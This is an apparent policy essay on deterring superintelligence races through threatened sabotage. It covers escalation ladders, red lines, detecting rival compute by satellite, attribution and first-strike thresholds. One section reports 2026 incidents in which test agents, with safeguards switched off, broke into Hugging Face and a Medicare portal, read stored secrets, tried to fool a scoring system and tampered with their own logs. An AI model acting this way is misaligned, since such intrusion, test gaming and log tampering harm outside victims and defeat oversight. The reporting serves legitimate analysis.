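Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange sabotage in a similar order, from spying to wider war. Gradual escalation gives the target several chances to back down. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that it also lets a state that is unsure which methods will work try the mild ones first. MIRI is a research group that wants governments to halt frontier AI development.

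| Rung | Nearest step in Kahn's ladder | Would the target recognise it as a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None; it goes on all the time | No |
| Covert sabotage | Rung 8, clandestine harassment | Only if it discovers the sabotage and guesses the reason |
| Open cyberattack | Also rung 8 | As hostile, yes; as a message about AI, only if someone explains it |
| Strikes on data centres | Rung 28, attacks on costly installations | Yes |
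| Wider war | Rung 12 and above | Yes, though the link to AI may be lost |

Covert sabotage is the weakest signal because the secrecy that protects the attacker from retaliation also hides the warning. A company whose training run fails will first look for a fault in its own systems, and it can restart from a copy saved before the failure. Delaney suggests that China might hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, which the police would probably treat as an ordinary crime. An attacker can privately explain what it did and why, but it then loses the protection of secrecy.

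War games offer a little evidence on the lower rungs. Abecassis reports that in exercises based on *AI 2027* and in another called Superintelligence Rising, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects somewhat but did not stop them. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, but has not seen sabotage of any kind halt AI development in such a game. If the same happened in reality, covert sabotage would become routine and would therefore be a poor signal that a rival has crossed a red line.

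Strikes on data centres have the opposite problem, since everyone would recognise them and the target might think them far more serious than the attacker intended. Kahn put the first attacks on an enemy's homeland at rung 26, above a limited nuclear war elsewhere. His rung 28 covers attacks on property such as bridges, dams and uranium enrichment plants, and a data centre is a fair modern equivalent. He had nuclear strikes in mind, so a conventional missile would rank lower. Even so, the MAIM ladder goes from hacking to bombing a nuclear power's homeland in one step. Kahn's ladder has public steps in between that take time, such as breaking off diplomatic relations, ultimatums and blockades. A government that wanted to use the MAIM ladder should add similar steps.

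The two countries would also have different rungs on their escalation ladders. If China cannot launch a long-range missile that American commanders would recognise as conventional, it has no option between a cyberattack and something that looks like a nuclear strike. Britain and France had a similar gap in the Cold War.

At the top rung, the threat also changes from deterrence by denial (sabotaging an AI project) to deterrence by punishment (attacking a rival's ports or power stations over its AI programme). Abecassis thinks MAIM would need threats of punishment to outweigh the prize of superintelligence, and that they carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled war.

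An escalation ladder also needs a way to de-escalate. Kahn observed that one side can start a quarrel but it usually takes two to make an agreement. A company under attack has little reason to stop its project unless it knows what would end the attacks, such as cancelling a particular training run or admitting inspectors.

### What makes a red line work

Abecassis draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the academic literature, especially Mazarr's work. Three concern the red line itself. The rival must be unable to do the feared thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and state it clearly. The other four are that the rival believes the state can carry out its threat, that the rival believes it will do so, that the threatened harm is greater than the gain, and that the rival weighs harms against gains at all. A response must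 also come in time, which matters more for AI than for an invasion that takes months to prepare.

His own example is Taiwan. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island, but everyone would notice if China crossed the red line by launching a large-scale attack. The possible red lines for AI are less obvious.

| Question | Compute threshold | Dangerous capability | Intelligence recursion |
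|---|---|---|---|
| Could a rival get superintelligence without crossing it? | Yes, as training methods improve | Unlikely, if the capability is well chosen | Possibly, but recursion is the expected route |
| Can a rival see the crossing? | Usually, for large data centres | Only in models that companies release | With difficulty |
| Can a government state it clearly? | Yes, as a number | Partly, as a test result | Not yet |
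| How much time is left to respond? | Months or years | Perhaps none | Disputed |
| Would the threat be believable? | Hardly, for one more data centre | Somewhat | More than for the others |

A compute threshold might forbid training runs, or concentrations of chips, above a certain size. It is easy to state but goes out of date. At the rates of progress in the earlier example, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 1,560 within four years, and the lower limit would apply to many ordinary businesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, accepted a version of this line in 2023 when he called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". Abecassis also prefers lines at chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute, though he concedes they would delay some of AI's benefits.

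A red line drawn at a dangerous capability is closer to what governments fear. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and its abilities may grow after training when someone connects it to new tools. Threats work by influencing decisions, but a company may cross this kind of line without deciding to. Capability tests are therefore more useful for domestic safety rules, under which a company can stop and report what it has found, than as a trigger for foreign sabotage.

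Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at recursion, such as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Few governments would doubt that this was serious, so a threat to respond to it is easier to believe than a threat over an extra data centre. But Abecassis points out that this is about as late as a state could react, and that the step from permitted work, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive weapon could be very short.

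Lines closer to superintelligence are therefore easier to justify enforcing but leave less time to enforce them. Inspections would help with these later lines, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres. He calls such a threat unprecedented, and rivals would resist it as blackmail. An agreed exchange of inspections avoids the problem, but it relies more on bargaining than on the threat of sabotage.

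### At what percentage should a rival act?

To see what watching for a recursion would be like, suppose an American AI company announces that its own model "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise the work, and the company's own models do the rating.

Under Hendrycks's definition, this is not yet a recursion because the work is not fully autonomous. The percentage could reach 100 without meeting that definition if the company kept people to approve the model's proposals. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything would hardly slow the research down, so a rival would need to set its red line at some lower percentage.

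If the model does the work it leads ten times as fast as people would, the rest goes at the old pace, and neither part can run ahead of the other, then research as a whole runs 1/(1 − f + f/10) times as fast as before, where f is the share of the work the model leads. The table also gives two projections of when the model would lead each share, both based on 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. One adds the same number of percentage points every month. The other follows an S-curve, which rises fastest in the middle and slows near 100 per cent.

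| Share of research the model leads | Speed of research | Months after August, steady growth | Months after August, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 12 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 15 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 18 | 10 |

No row clearly marks the start of a recursion. Much of the acceleration comes after 90 per cent, so a rival might choose that as its limit. If it needed three months to confirm the figure, give a warning and act, and the published figure was a month old, it would have to act on a figure from four months before the limit was reached. That figure would be 73 per cent on steady growth and 46 per cent on the S-curve, which would reach 46 per cent about six weeks after the August figure. Two data points are too few to tell which curve is right, so a careful rival would have to move while people still led more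 than half of the work. The American government would probably see that as an unprovoked attack on a company using good software.

On steady growth the share rises by about four points a month, and going from 26 to 30 per cent would speed up research by about 5 per cent. No government would risk war over a gain that small, so in any given month it has reason to wait. Strategists use the term salami slicing for taking something in steps too small to fight over. RAND researchers have described how Russia, China and Iran stretch American thresholds with measures short of war. An AI company can produce the same pattern without intending to, just by trying to work faster. Delaney notes that the United States could also expand its data centres and training runs gradually, never giving China a clear moment to intervene.

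A threat would also make the measurement less reliable. The 26 per cent depends on how the company defines leading and on its own models' judgement, and it leaves out every other company. If a foreign government announced that it would attack when the figure reached 50 per cent, the company would have good reason to define leading more narrowly or stop publishing the number. A red line should therefore rest on something the target does not report about itself, or on figures that both sides can check. A rival might get this information from its intelligence services or from inspectors both sides accept.

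### Days or years

Analysts disagree about how much warning a rival would get after research became fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis fears that a recursion could take only days to weeks. In his essay for MIRI, he writes less specifically that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for others to identify and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion starts. If that proves too short, they would use inspections to support earlier red lines.

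Whether an escalation ladder is useful depends on how long the recursion lasts. Suppose a government needs 30 days to be sure that a recursion has begun, 30 days to warn the rival and wait for a reply, and 30 days each to try covert sabotage and an open cyberattack. It would be ready to consider strikes after 120 days, which leaves plenty of time if the recursion lasts 18 months. If the recursion lasts only three weeks, the government would still be confirming the reports and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting near the top of the ladder.

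Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither estimate has direct support. Both sides may be right about different stages, with a gradual rise in automation followed by a fast finish. A government that assumes a recursion will take days may waste a warning by drawing its line too early, but one that assumes years may draw it too late to matter. That is a reason to use an early line for talks and mild measures and to reserve a later one for serious sabotage.

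### Whether to leave the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. Their main precedent is America's vague threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks. They also point to the law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people without defining exactly what is allowed. Delaney adds that nobody has told Russia exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response. Kahn thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a country better than the certainty of lesser damage. Schelling compared a crisis to two people roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards the edge, neither of whom knows which step will make them slip.

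Some vagueness is unavoidable. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that leaders may not know their own preferences until they act. The Chinese government, for example, probably does not know what share of research it would tolerate being automated.

The precedents cover less than they seem to, however. When a drone enters Polish airspace or a cyberattack blacks out a city, both sides know what has happened and are unsure only about the response. With a recursion, they could disagree about whether anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would mean too little to influence anyone. The legal comparison is also weak because courts define "reasonable" case by case. Kahn wrote of a world with "no legislature to set new rules", and Washington and Beijing have no shared court either. Regular talks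 about particular projects, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, could do some of a court's work.

Suppose the next step in automating research is worth 20 units to the United States, and American officials see a one-in-three chance that it crosses China's secret red line and triggers sabotage. If sabotage would do 60 units of harm, the step's expected value is 20 × 2/3 − 60 × 1/3, or about −7, so they hold back, perhaps from something China would have tolerated. If sabotage would do only 30 units of harm, the expected value is about +3, so they go ahead, and one time in three they end up in a conflict that a known line would have prevented. A vague line therefore works best when the threatened response is severe, such as nuclear retaliation. Credible threats of AI sabotage are mostly mild, so they need clearer lines.

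### A checklist for a proposed red line

1. Write the line as a question with a yes-or-no answer. "Has the company automated its research?" fails.
2. Look for ways to reach the feared result without crossing the line, including better training methods, rented chips and a human who approves everything.
3. Find out who produces the evidence and what they gain by shading it.
4. Count how many ordinary projects would cross the line in the next two years. If there are many, nobody will believe the threat.
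5. Add up the days needed to notice a crossing, confirm it, send a warning and try each rung. The total should be shorter than the fastest plausible path from the line to the feared result.
6. Ask someone who knows the rival's government how it would interpret the first response, and whether it would connect that response with the line.
7. State what the rival could do to make the sabotage stop.
8. Apply the line to your own companies. A government that would not accept it at home is asking for surrender, and the rival will treat it that way.
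9. Set a date for revising it, since a limit that fits this year's chips and models may be useless in two years.

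## Detecting a rival's progress and tracing an attack

A red line is useful only if someone notices when a rival crosses it, and a government whose AI project fails has to find out whether the project was attacked. Without a treaty, a government depends on its own spies and on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intercepts it can use without entering another country. Governments learned a great deal about nuclear programmes this way, though less than people often assume.

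### What satellites and seismic stations revealed

Building a nuclear bomb takes large industrial sites, and testing one leaves traces far away. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane near the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, held five days earlier. From 1960, American satellites photographed Soviet missile sites, and seismic stations detected underground explosions on other continents.

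Interpreting the signals was harder. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. American analysts had estimated the size of the explosions partly from tests in Nevada, but the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better, so the same blast looked larger there. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Experts still disagree about whether it was a test.

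Satellites also could not photograph the inside of a building, and people who knew when they would pass overhead could hide their work. In 1995 satellite pictures showed India preparing a nuclear test, and Washington pressed it to stop. Indian engineers did much of the work for the May 1998 tests at night, and the CIA learned of the tests from India's announcement. In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a plant at Yongbyon with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades, but Hecker had expected to see only a few small groups of centrifuges.

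The United States misjudged China's first test in 1964 for the same reason. Photographs correctly showed that a test site in the western desert could be ready within about two months, but they did not show what China's uranium plant was producing.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Large data centres are easy to photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists three signs of a data centre: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which in China often sits inside a plain rectangular building. Analysts measure the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity a site can use. That total is typically about 1.3 times what the computers alone need, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

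Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* explains that coloured smears on the cooling towers in an August 2026 image came from moving fans, which helped convince analysts that one building was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the processing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

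The photographs help to establish the site's power but not the type of chip it uses. To work out the type, Epoch AI uses Huawei's disclosures and information about which chips are available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, 170 MW would run about 131,000 H100s, so an analyst who mistook Huawei's chips for H100s would overstate the site's processing power by about 60 per cent.

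| What a government wants to know | Where it can look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large sites are | Satellite photographs, power lines, building permits | Small, underground and underwater sites |
| How many chips a rival has | Customs, production and sales records | Smuggled and rented chips |
| How good its AI is | Tests of published models | Models that companies keep to themselves |
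| What methods it uses | Papers, released code, researchers' movements | Unpublished algorithms |
| What a cluster of chips is running | Spies, intercepts, intrusion into networks | Almost everything, without access to the inside |

Small sites are a serious gap in detection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones among ordinary buildings. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It could name the owners of 15.7 million, but hundreds of thousands or even millions of the rest have no known owner. An intelligence service could do better, but it would have many buildings to check.

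The gap is also likely to grow. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s for 100 days, and that better methods halve the number of chips needed every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. After two years the model would need 25,000 H100-equivalents, and a 10 MW site could hold about 25,600. A project that takes a conspicuous data centre today would then fit into one that satellites might miss.

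A rival could also hide a large site, though this is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public satellite images show the power lines of aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, and that burying such lines would be slow and also visible. A rival might avoid the grid by using reactors like those on aircraft carriers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a working site on the seabed might escape detection, but that satellites watching fabrication yards and cable-laying ships would probably catch its construction or maintenance. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a rival can disguise their construction as mining, but once finished they may be easier to detect than seabed sites. A government that starts looking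 after construction may therefore have missed its best chance of finding an underwater site.

Knowing where a data center is reveals little about how it is used, because the cooling fans run whether the chips are used to serve customers or to develop the next model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China uses its compute without knowing who the customers are. Intelligence recursion, which MAIM's supporters most want to deter, might therefore begin without any change visible to satellites. A spy or whistleblower inside the company would reveal more than another satellite.

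Researchers' behaviour can hint at a rival's progress. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Such silence is weaker evidence in AI because companies routinely keep their methods from commercial competitors.

### How far behind China is

Wildeford and Delaney estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones from 2022 to 2025. That estimate is now old, and later evidence is mixed. The American advantage in compute suggests that the gap could widen. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to reconstruct the July attack on its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events. It did so because the safeguards on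 commercial models blocked the attack code it needed to analyse. This shows that a Chinese model could do difficult technical work, but not that it matched the best American ones.

Comparing published models also misses the models that companies have not released. One of the models behind the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to publish. Suppose American companies hold a model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. An American lead of six months in published models would then be a real lead of nine months. If the holding times were reversed, the real lead would be three months. A government deciding whether to wait or to sabotage its rival could choose differently at three months than at nine.

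### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, considers poor observation the most substantial weakness of MAIM. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, identifies four difficulties:

- Chips, compute and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much.
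- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can recognise it.
- Development is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so observation can itself raise tension.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. The company developed it with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models required, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. The news cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which Arnold takes as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

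The surprise supports his point about algorithms, but the evidence was public. DeepSeek had published the model underlying R1, with a technical paper, in December 2024. The officials could easily collect this evidence, but they needed people who could quickly explain its importance. They would have no such paper for a secret military project.

Arnold thinks China can detect its rival's progress more easily than the United States can, because security at American companies is lax. The United States can examine the open models that Chinese companies publish, but would find it harder to get spies into those companies.

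Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same reply they give their other critics, that such dangers come from the race rather than from MAIM. They are right about where the problem starts, but the threat of sabotage gives each side a new reason to hide its progress. Arnold expects a threatened state to spread false information that understates its progress, and without the threat it would not have this reason to do so.

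### What one warning is worth

An intelligence service can raise a false alarm by mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, for example when a rival country buys chips for a national cloud service. It can also miss a real bid. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 suspected projects, or 5 per cent, are real. An indicator that catches 90 per cent of the real projects but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 90 real projects and 190 harmless ones. A flagged project therefore has a 90 in 280, or 32 per cent, chance of being real. About two in three alarms are false, despite the indicator's apparent accuracy, because harmless projects far outnumber real ones.

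If a second indicator is equally accurate and independent of the first, a harmless project that sets off the first is no more likely than any other harmless project to set off the second. The second indicator then flags 81 of the 90 real projects and only 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so a project that sets off both has an 81 per cent chance of being real.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real projects flagged, of 100 | Harmless projects flagged, of 1,900 | Chance that an alarm is real |
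|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator | 99 | 361 | 22% |
| One indicator alone | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Both, if independent | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| Both, if closely related | 81 | 152 | 35% |

In the last row, the second indicator flags 80 per cent of the harmless projects that had already set off the first. The second warning then adds almost nothing, but officials who assume the two indicators are independent will believe they have reached 81 per cent.

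In practice, indicators are usually related, because one innocent cause can produce several of them. A company building an ordinary cloud service buys chips, orders power, hires engineers and stops talking to journalists. Reports can also share a source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. Deception can also link indicators. A rival that hides its chip purchases will probably hide its hiring too, so several reassuring signs may come from a single plan to mislead.

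The initial probability that a site houses a real bid matters as much as the indicators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If just one of them housed a real bid, a single warning about a site would imply about a 2 per cent chance that it was the one, and two independent warnings about 14 per cent. Analysts can make an alarm more informative by looking for signs that a harmless project would not produce, such as a company giving up profitable customers to free its chips for research.

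### Missiles, sabotage and ordinary faults

After an attack, a state needs to establish who carried it out and on whose orders, which is called attribution. For a long-range missile, most of this can be known before the warhead lands, because infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch within about a minute and radar tracks the missile's path. A missile launched from a submarine is harder to trace to a country, but very few countries have such missiles.

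Cyber sabotage leaves evidence that the attacker can erase or forge. Stuxnet changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, so the machines appeared to be failing by themselves. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code resembling that of a North Korean group, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make such forgery easier by imitating another country's coding style and methods of operation.

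AI projects break down so often that sabotage is unusually easy to hide. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run for its Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults. A saboteur who caused one more each day would raise the total by about 13 per cent, which engineers might blame on a bad batch of chips. A government expecting sabotage could just as easily mistake a run of bad luck for an attack.

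### AI agents that attack without orders

In 2026 investigators encountered a case that the usual idea of attribution does not cover, in which an AI system broke into another organisation's computers without anyone ordering it to. The attack on Hugging Face was the first of this kind to attract wide attention. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking other systems.

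Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using AI software that sorts through security alerts. In its 16 July disclosure, it said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was behind it. The agents had operated through many short-lived test environments and public web services, so they left no obvious trail to a company.

OpenAI did not at first recognise the attack as its own. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on the 20th, and it admitted responsibility on the 21st. Its first public account said that its security team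 had discovered the activity internally, but the internal alert came six days after the attack ended and after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, and ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers.

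Establishing the motive took even longer. OpenAI first said the agents had been looking for the test's answers. In August, after examining about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions. Investigators could correct the first explanation only because OpenAI gave them the agents' written reasoning, which a foreign government would not normally have.

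In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents in chronological order, show how long news of the breach took to spread.

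| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Peak on 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew of an intrusion | By 16 July, from its own detection | September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Head of government's office knew | Not applicable | 19 September |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, during a review of billions of test and training runs, and at least another 29 days to report it. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency initially rated the incident low-impact, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand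 the facts before reporting the breach, but now thought it better to report partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email.

Such incidents have happened repeatedly. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four more in October, and that it rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose those two. California's attorney general alleged 80 incidents when he sued the company in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's disclosures come from a search that is still going on.

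Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and its staff had traced the intrusion to OpenAI in late June. Beijing would have asked Washington for an explanation. American officials would have sincerely denied any attack, because no official had ordered one and OpenAI had not yet found it. Chinese officials would have had technical evidence contradicting the denial. A hotline would not have solved this, since officials can use it to share only what the developer already knows. The accidents also give governments that deliberately sabotage a rival an excuse, because they can now blame a badly supervised commercial agent.

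### Whether deterrence needs attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that the threat of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace the saboteur. This is plausible before an attack, because a company that knows several governments could disrupt its training run has reason to be cautious, just as a shipowner may avoid pirate waters without knowing which pirates are there.

The threat works only if holding back makes the target safer. In the earlier example, where a state that held back kept a profitable AI industry, sabotage deterred racing if it succeeded more than 58 per cent of the time. That assumed nobody would attack a state that held back. If mistaken or accidental attacks hit such a state 20 per cent of the time and did the same damage, the required success rate would rise to 67 per cent. If they hit it 40 per cent of the time, the required rate would be 75 per cent. False alarms and stray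 agents therefore weaken the threat, because they can harm a state even if it holds back.

A government that cannot identify who sabotaged its AI project may retaliate against the rival it already suspects. For example, Russia, whose AI industry is much weaker than that of the United States or China, could sabotage an American project and leave Washington to blame China.

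## Judging whether a crisis would push either side to strike first

A government that blames a rival for sabotage, or expects to be sabotaged, has to decide whether to wait or attack first. In 1960 Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

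### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" can turn a small risk of attack into a large one even if neither side wants war. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance of attacking in a crisis for reasons of its own, and fear adds a fraction r of the other's total chance of attacking. If both judge each other correctly, each has a total chance of 0.05/(1 − r). That is about 6 per cent if r is 0.1, 10 per cent if r is 0.5 and 50 per cent if r is 0.9.

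The fraction r depends on how much a government gains by going first. In the 1950s, when bombers on known airfields carried most nuclear weapons, the gain was large. Ten governments met in Geneva in November and December 1958 to look for ways to prevent surprise attack, but reached no agreement. The superpowers then reduced the gain from striking first separately, without having to trust each other. The first American submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960, the first Minuteman silos were ready in 1962, and the Soviet Union deployed similar weapons later in the decade. Each side could then wait during an alarm instead of launching, and knew that the other could too.

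### What would count as a first strike

In an AI race, three acts could play the part of a first strike.

| Act | What the attacker hopes for | What the victim still has | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a rival's AI project | Months of delay | Staff, copies of its models, cyber units, missiles | Stuxnet |
| Sprinting to superintelligence | A lead that keeps growing | Everything, until the lead produces new weapons | American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 |
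| Going to war before a rival's lead matures | An end to the rival's programme | Nuclear forces, unless the attacker can destroy them | American debate about China's bomb, 1963–64 |

A nuclear first strike aims to destroy the weapons a rival would retaliate with, whereas sabotaging a data centre leaves the rival's hackers and missiles untouched. Suppose a government sees a one-in-three chance that its rival will sabotage it, causing 60 units of damage. If striking first prevented this, the strike would be worth 20 units for that reason alone. If the rival could still attack afterwards, the strike would give no protection and would probably provoke the attack. Data centres are as exposed as the parked bombers of the 1950s, but for now their owners do not need them to retaliate.

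If armed forces came to rely on AI agents for cyberattack and defence, the data centres running those agents would become weapons as well as valuable assets. Each side would then have reason to destroy the other's before its own were attacked. Governments could reduce this danger by running military agents on well-protected computers separate from the clusters where companies develop new models.

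A state may still sabotage a rival just to slow it down. RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. In the model, the option of preemptive strikes makes the race even less stable. For now, though, the main temptation is preventive, meaning that a government is more likely to attack because it fears being in a weak position in two years than because it expects an attack tomorrow.

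### Whether anything survives a rival's lead

Nuclear forces are the obvious candidate for a second-strike capability that a rival's AI could not eliminate. If Fearon and Delaney are right that even very advanced AI would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race can still make invasion too dangerous to attempt.

Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against slower losses. They would not stop a superior AI from winning a country's export markets, penetrating its networks or manipulating its politics, because a threat of nuclear war over these would be hard to believe. To survive such losses, a country must be able to recover or respond in kind. It is easy to keep copies of a model in several places, since even a very large one fits on a few hard drives, but the chips to run it are much harder to duplicate.

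A government may also be wrong about what would survive an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. Both sides might then expect to win. Like Mueller, they warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack, so Fearon's argument makes a first strike less likely only if both countries' leaders believe it.

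### The threshold for striking first

Suppose that striking a rival's AI programme is certain to end the danger but brings a state an expected loss of 40, including losses from retaliation and a wider war. Being dominated brings a loss of 100, and waiting brings no loss if the danger turns out to be false. If p is the probability that waiting leads to domination, the expected loss from waiting is 100p. This exceeds the loss from striking when p is above 40 per cent, so the state strikes if it believes p is above that threshold. If resilience reduces the loss from domination to 50, the expected loss from waiting falls to 50p and the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

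The same reasoning can account for the chance that a strike fails and for the value of peace. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, q the probability that a strike works, C the state's loss from striking, L its loss from being dominated, and G its gain from peace if the danger is not real. Striking makes sense when p is greater than (C + G)/(qL + G).

In the Perry World House collection, Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into protecting oneself, threatening to respond, and offering reassurance and rewards. Each changes a different number in the formula.

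| What changes | New value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C = 40, L = 100, q = 1, G = 0 | 40% |
| Resilience halves the cost of losing the race | L = 50 | 80% |
| Hardened sites halve the chance that a strike works | q = 0.5 | 80% |
| A threat of retaliation makes striking dearer | C = 60 | 60% |
| Trade or shared technology makes peace worth more | G = 20 | 50% |

Retaliation is the least dependable of these against covert attacks. Mueller notes that many attacks, such as sabotage or assassination, might never be discovered, and a state that expects to stay hidden will not count retaliation in C. Hardening and resilience work even against an attacker that the victim cannot identify.

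The figure a government assigns to domination depends mostly on what it believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believe AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, especially if the owner cannot credibly promise not to use it to dominate them. A government that put the harm of domination at 200 would strike at 20 per cent. Leaders who tell their public that the winner of the AI race will rule the world lower their rival's threshold for striking as well as their own.

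### What a warning would justify

These thresholds can be compared with the warning probabilities in the earlier example, which are the chances that a project triggering a warning is a real bid for dominance.

| Evidence | Chance of domination | Threshold of 40% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 32% | Wait | Wait |
| Two closely related warnings | 35% | Wait | Wait |
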